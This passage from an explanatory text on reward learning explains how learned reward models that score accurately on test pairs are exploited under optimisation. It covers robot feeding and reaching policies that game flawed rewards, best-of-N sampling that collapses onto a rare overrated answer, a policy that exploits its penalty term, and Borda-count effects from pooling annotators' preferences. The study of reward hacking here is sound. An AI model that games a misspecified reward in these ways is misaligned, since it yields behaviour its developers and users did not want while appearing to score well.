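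The largest data set had 52,326 labelled pairs. This is exactly the number of pairs 324 runs can form, so the data covered much less behaviour than one might expect from the number of labels. The team fitted a network to the labels and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy, test pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
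|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training cannot explain the failures, because in all three tasks the training procedure found behaviour that scored much higher on the learned reward than the right behaviour did. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

In most of the feeding robot's runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, where moving closer reduces both the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The policy trained on this reward therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Similarly, the straight line and the logarithmic curve for travel time gave very different predictions only outside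 the range of the data.

In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the training runs, and the trained arm just spun. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the result. This did not help in the feeding task, where the true reward also used the misleading input.

The method did work in some conditions. In one version of the feeding task, the policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97 percent of the time. When the team left information about the food out of the reward network's input, success fell to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it.

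### Why optimisation finds the errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a reward that looks good until someone maximises it. A chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

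The learned reward is wrong only about comparisons with C. If a tester draws pairs of different answers from the chatbot, the reward ranks 92 percent of them correctly. But C has the highest reward, so a chatbot trained to maximise the reward would always give C, the worst answer.

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to use a reward model without further training. The chatbot writes $N$ answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In this example, the average quality rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four, because the reward model usually gives A a higher score than B. The average falls to 0.76 with 16 answers and 0.47 with 100, because C is then almost certain to be among them. Stronger optimisation therefore improves quality at first and then reduces it, even though the reward model and its accuracy on ordinary answers stay the same.

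In general, a low average error on the training distribution allows a large error on any kind of answer that is rare enough. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give an exact worst case for choosing among a robot's possible plans. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across $N$ candidate plans, then choosing the plan with the highest score guarantees only that

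$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \text{gain in score} - \sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}$$

where both gains are relative to the average candidate. With 256 candidates and normally distributed scores, the best score is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, but the possible loss is $16\,\sigma_e$. The choice is sure to help only if the errors vary less than 18 percent as much as the scores do. The worst case is extreme, since it requires the error to be concentrated on the chosen plan. But choosing the highest score favours plans that the model overrates, so the errors that matter are not a random sample.

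It also matters which answers the reward misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied rewards that reverse the order of the best answers and rank the others correctly. A model trained on such a reward could look acceptable while it stayed close to the original model, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away.

RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, but such penalties are not always enough. When Tien and colleagues penalized the robot for leaving the training distribution, it exploited the penalty term too, and its performance got worse.

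### Later tests, with people and language models

Bakshi and Bose tested for this kind of failure using human labels in a simulator that computes the true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. At each step, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations proposed a plan. A planner simulated 256 variations of that plan, scored them with a reward model, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. In a "hard" search, nearly all the weight goes to the plans with the highest scores.

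| Planner | Accuracy, held-out pairs | True reward | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | – | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, true reward | – | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, 500 synthetic labels | 88% | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Hard search, 300 human labels | 97% | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The most accurate reward model had the worst result. The person could not decide on 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner seems to have needed those pairs. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 by true reward, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random did not change that. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, the drawer never opened. Easy comparisons raise accuracy, but the planner has to choose between plans that are almost equally good.

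Search did improve the true reward on a task with a sliding window, at every number of labels tested. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also became safe on the drawer task, but not on a task in which the arm slides a plate.

A better check is to test the reward model on the plans it will rank. The drawer model with 88 percent accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward across the planner's own candidates. Collecting labels on the planner's own runs also helps. When half of the 500 labels came from those runs, the true reward rose from 504 to 834.

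Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found a similar gap with language models. They treated an existing reward model as the true reward, relabelled a standard data set of answers with it, and trained new reward models on the labels. One model, trained only on answers from the data set, correctly ranked 76.2 percent of pairs from the data set but only 58.7 percent of pairs of answers from the chatbot it was meant to train. Another, trained only on the chatbot's own answers, correctly ranked 63.0 percent of the data set's pairs and 66.0 percent of the chatbot's. A benchmark built from the data set would therefore rank the first model higher, even though it is worse at judging the chatbot's answers.

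Correlated features cause trouble here too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, planted a reward on written answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{truthfulness} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{instruction-following}$$

The reward model saw only the text and the resulting preferences. The researchers varied the correlation between the two features in the training data, then tested the model on similar data and on data in which the correlation was negative.

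| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem hardly shows up in an ordinary test. Suppose one answer is two points more truthful than another but one point worse at following instructions. The planted reward is a quarter of a point higher for the less truthful answer, but a model that weights the two features equally scores the more truthful one higher. Such pairs are rare in the full data set because the two features tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.63.

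One weakness of planted rewards for language is that the "true" reward is often another network, because nobody has a formula for good writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the planted reward comes from a model of the same family as the reward models under test. The paper warns that these models may share biases, in which case some of the apparent recovery would only reflect those biases. TasteNet had a similar advantage when a network built from straight-line pieces had to learn straight lines.

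### When the annotators disagree

All these tests assume that a single reward function produced the labels. In practice, developers pool choices from many people and fit one function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting score equal to an answer's average probability of being preferred to another answer.

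The proof is short if people compare every pair equally often. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero, so

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side is larger for answers with a higher reward, so ranking answers by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

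For example, suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest reward. The model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do. Unlimited data would not change this, because no single reward function can reproduce the percentages for all three pairs of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every such training objective contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developers meant to choose one.

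B may well be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The result is harder to defend when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose one unit of utility from reading about it, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but the fitted reward is lower for the answer that mentions the grant. If the low-income students gained only two units, users would lose 0.4 units on average. When each user always picks the answer they prefer, both cases produce identical comparisons, so no method could tell from the comparisons whether mentioning the grant is better on average.

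The team also tested the theorem with a utility function they chose themselves. Options were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was $a$. From 0.8 up, it was either $2a$ or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip, so the average was still $a$. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count instead of this average. The Borda formula gives the same score, 0.5, to an option with an average utility of 0.9 and an option with an average of 0.4.

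Pooling does less damage if the hidden differences affect every option independently and with the same distribution, because the fitted reward then usually ranks options by their average utility. Modelling the disagreement can also help. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained networks to output a range of possible utilities for each answer, using data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13 percent, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Nowak cites the Borda result as a reason for giving AllotNet several sets of weights.

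Finding out which groups exist is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, because pairwise choices alone are not enough. The crowded trains example had the same problem, and repeated choices by the same person helped there.

### When the exact reward is unnecessary

Skalse and colleagues point out that a developer often does not need the exact reward. The two rewards for delivering a cup differ at almost every important step, but they rank all policies in the same order because potential shaping shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the order. A recovery test that compared the rewards step by step would show a large error with no practical consequence, much as TasteNet's coefficient errors overstated its errors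 in the value of time.

A fairer test is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one, as Tien and colleagues did. In their robot experiments, the learned rewards failed this test. They were higher for a failed policy than for a successful one, so the differences between the learned and true rewards were not harmless.

A difference between the learned and true rewards that is harmless in one setting can become harmful in another. If a robot moves to a building where it can reach states that were unreachable before, the old comparisons don't constrain the learned rewards in those states. Skalse and colleagues also note that practical training may not find the best policy, so preserving the order of all policies may be safer than preserving only the best one.

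How far apart a reward model scores different answers can also matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but training by small adjustments depends on the gaps between scores. They compressed the true reward, keeping every ranking but separating the chatbot's answers much less. Training on this compressed reward improved the chatbot significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

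When several rewards fit the data but recommend different actions, the developer can choose the action with the best worst case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach and measures how much the ambiguity can reduce performance. In the example with three runs, suppose the middle run is worth either 6 points or 1. Choosing the middle run could yield only 1 point, while the even gamble between the best and worst runs has an expected value of 5 in both cases. The robot should therefore gamble, and the developer doesn't need to learn which reward is true.
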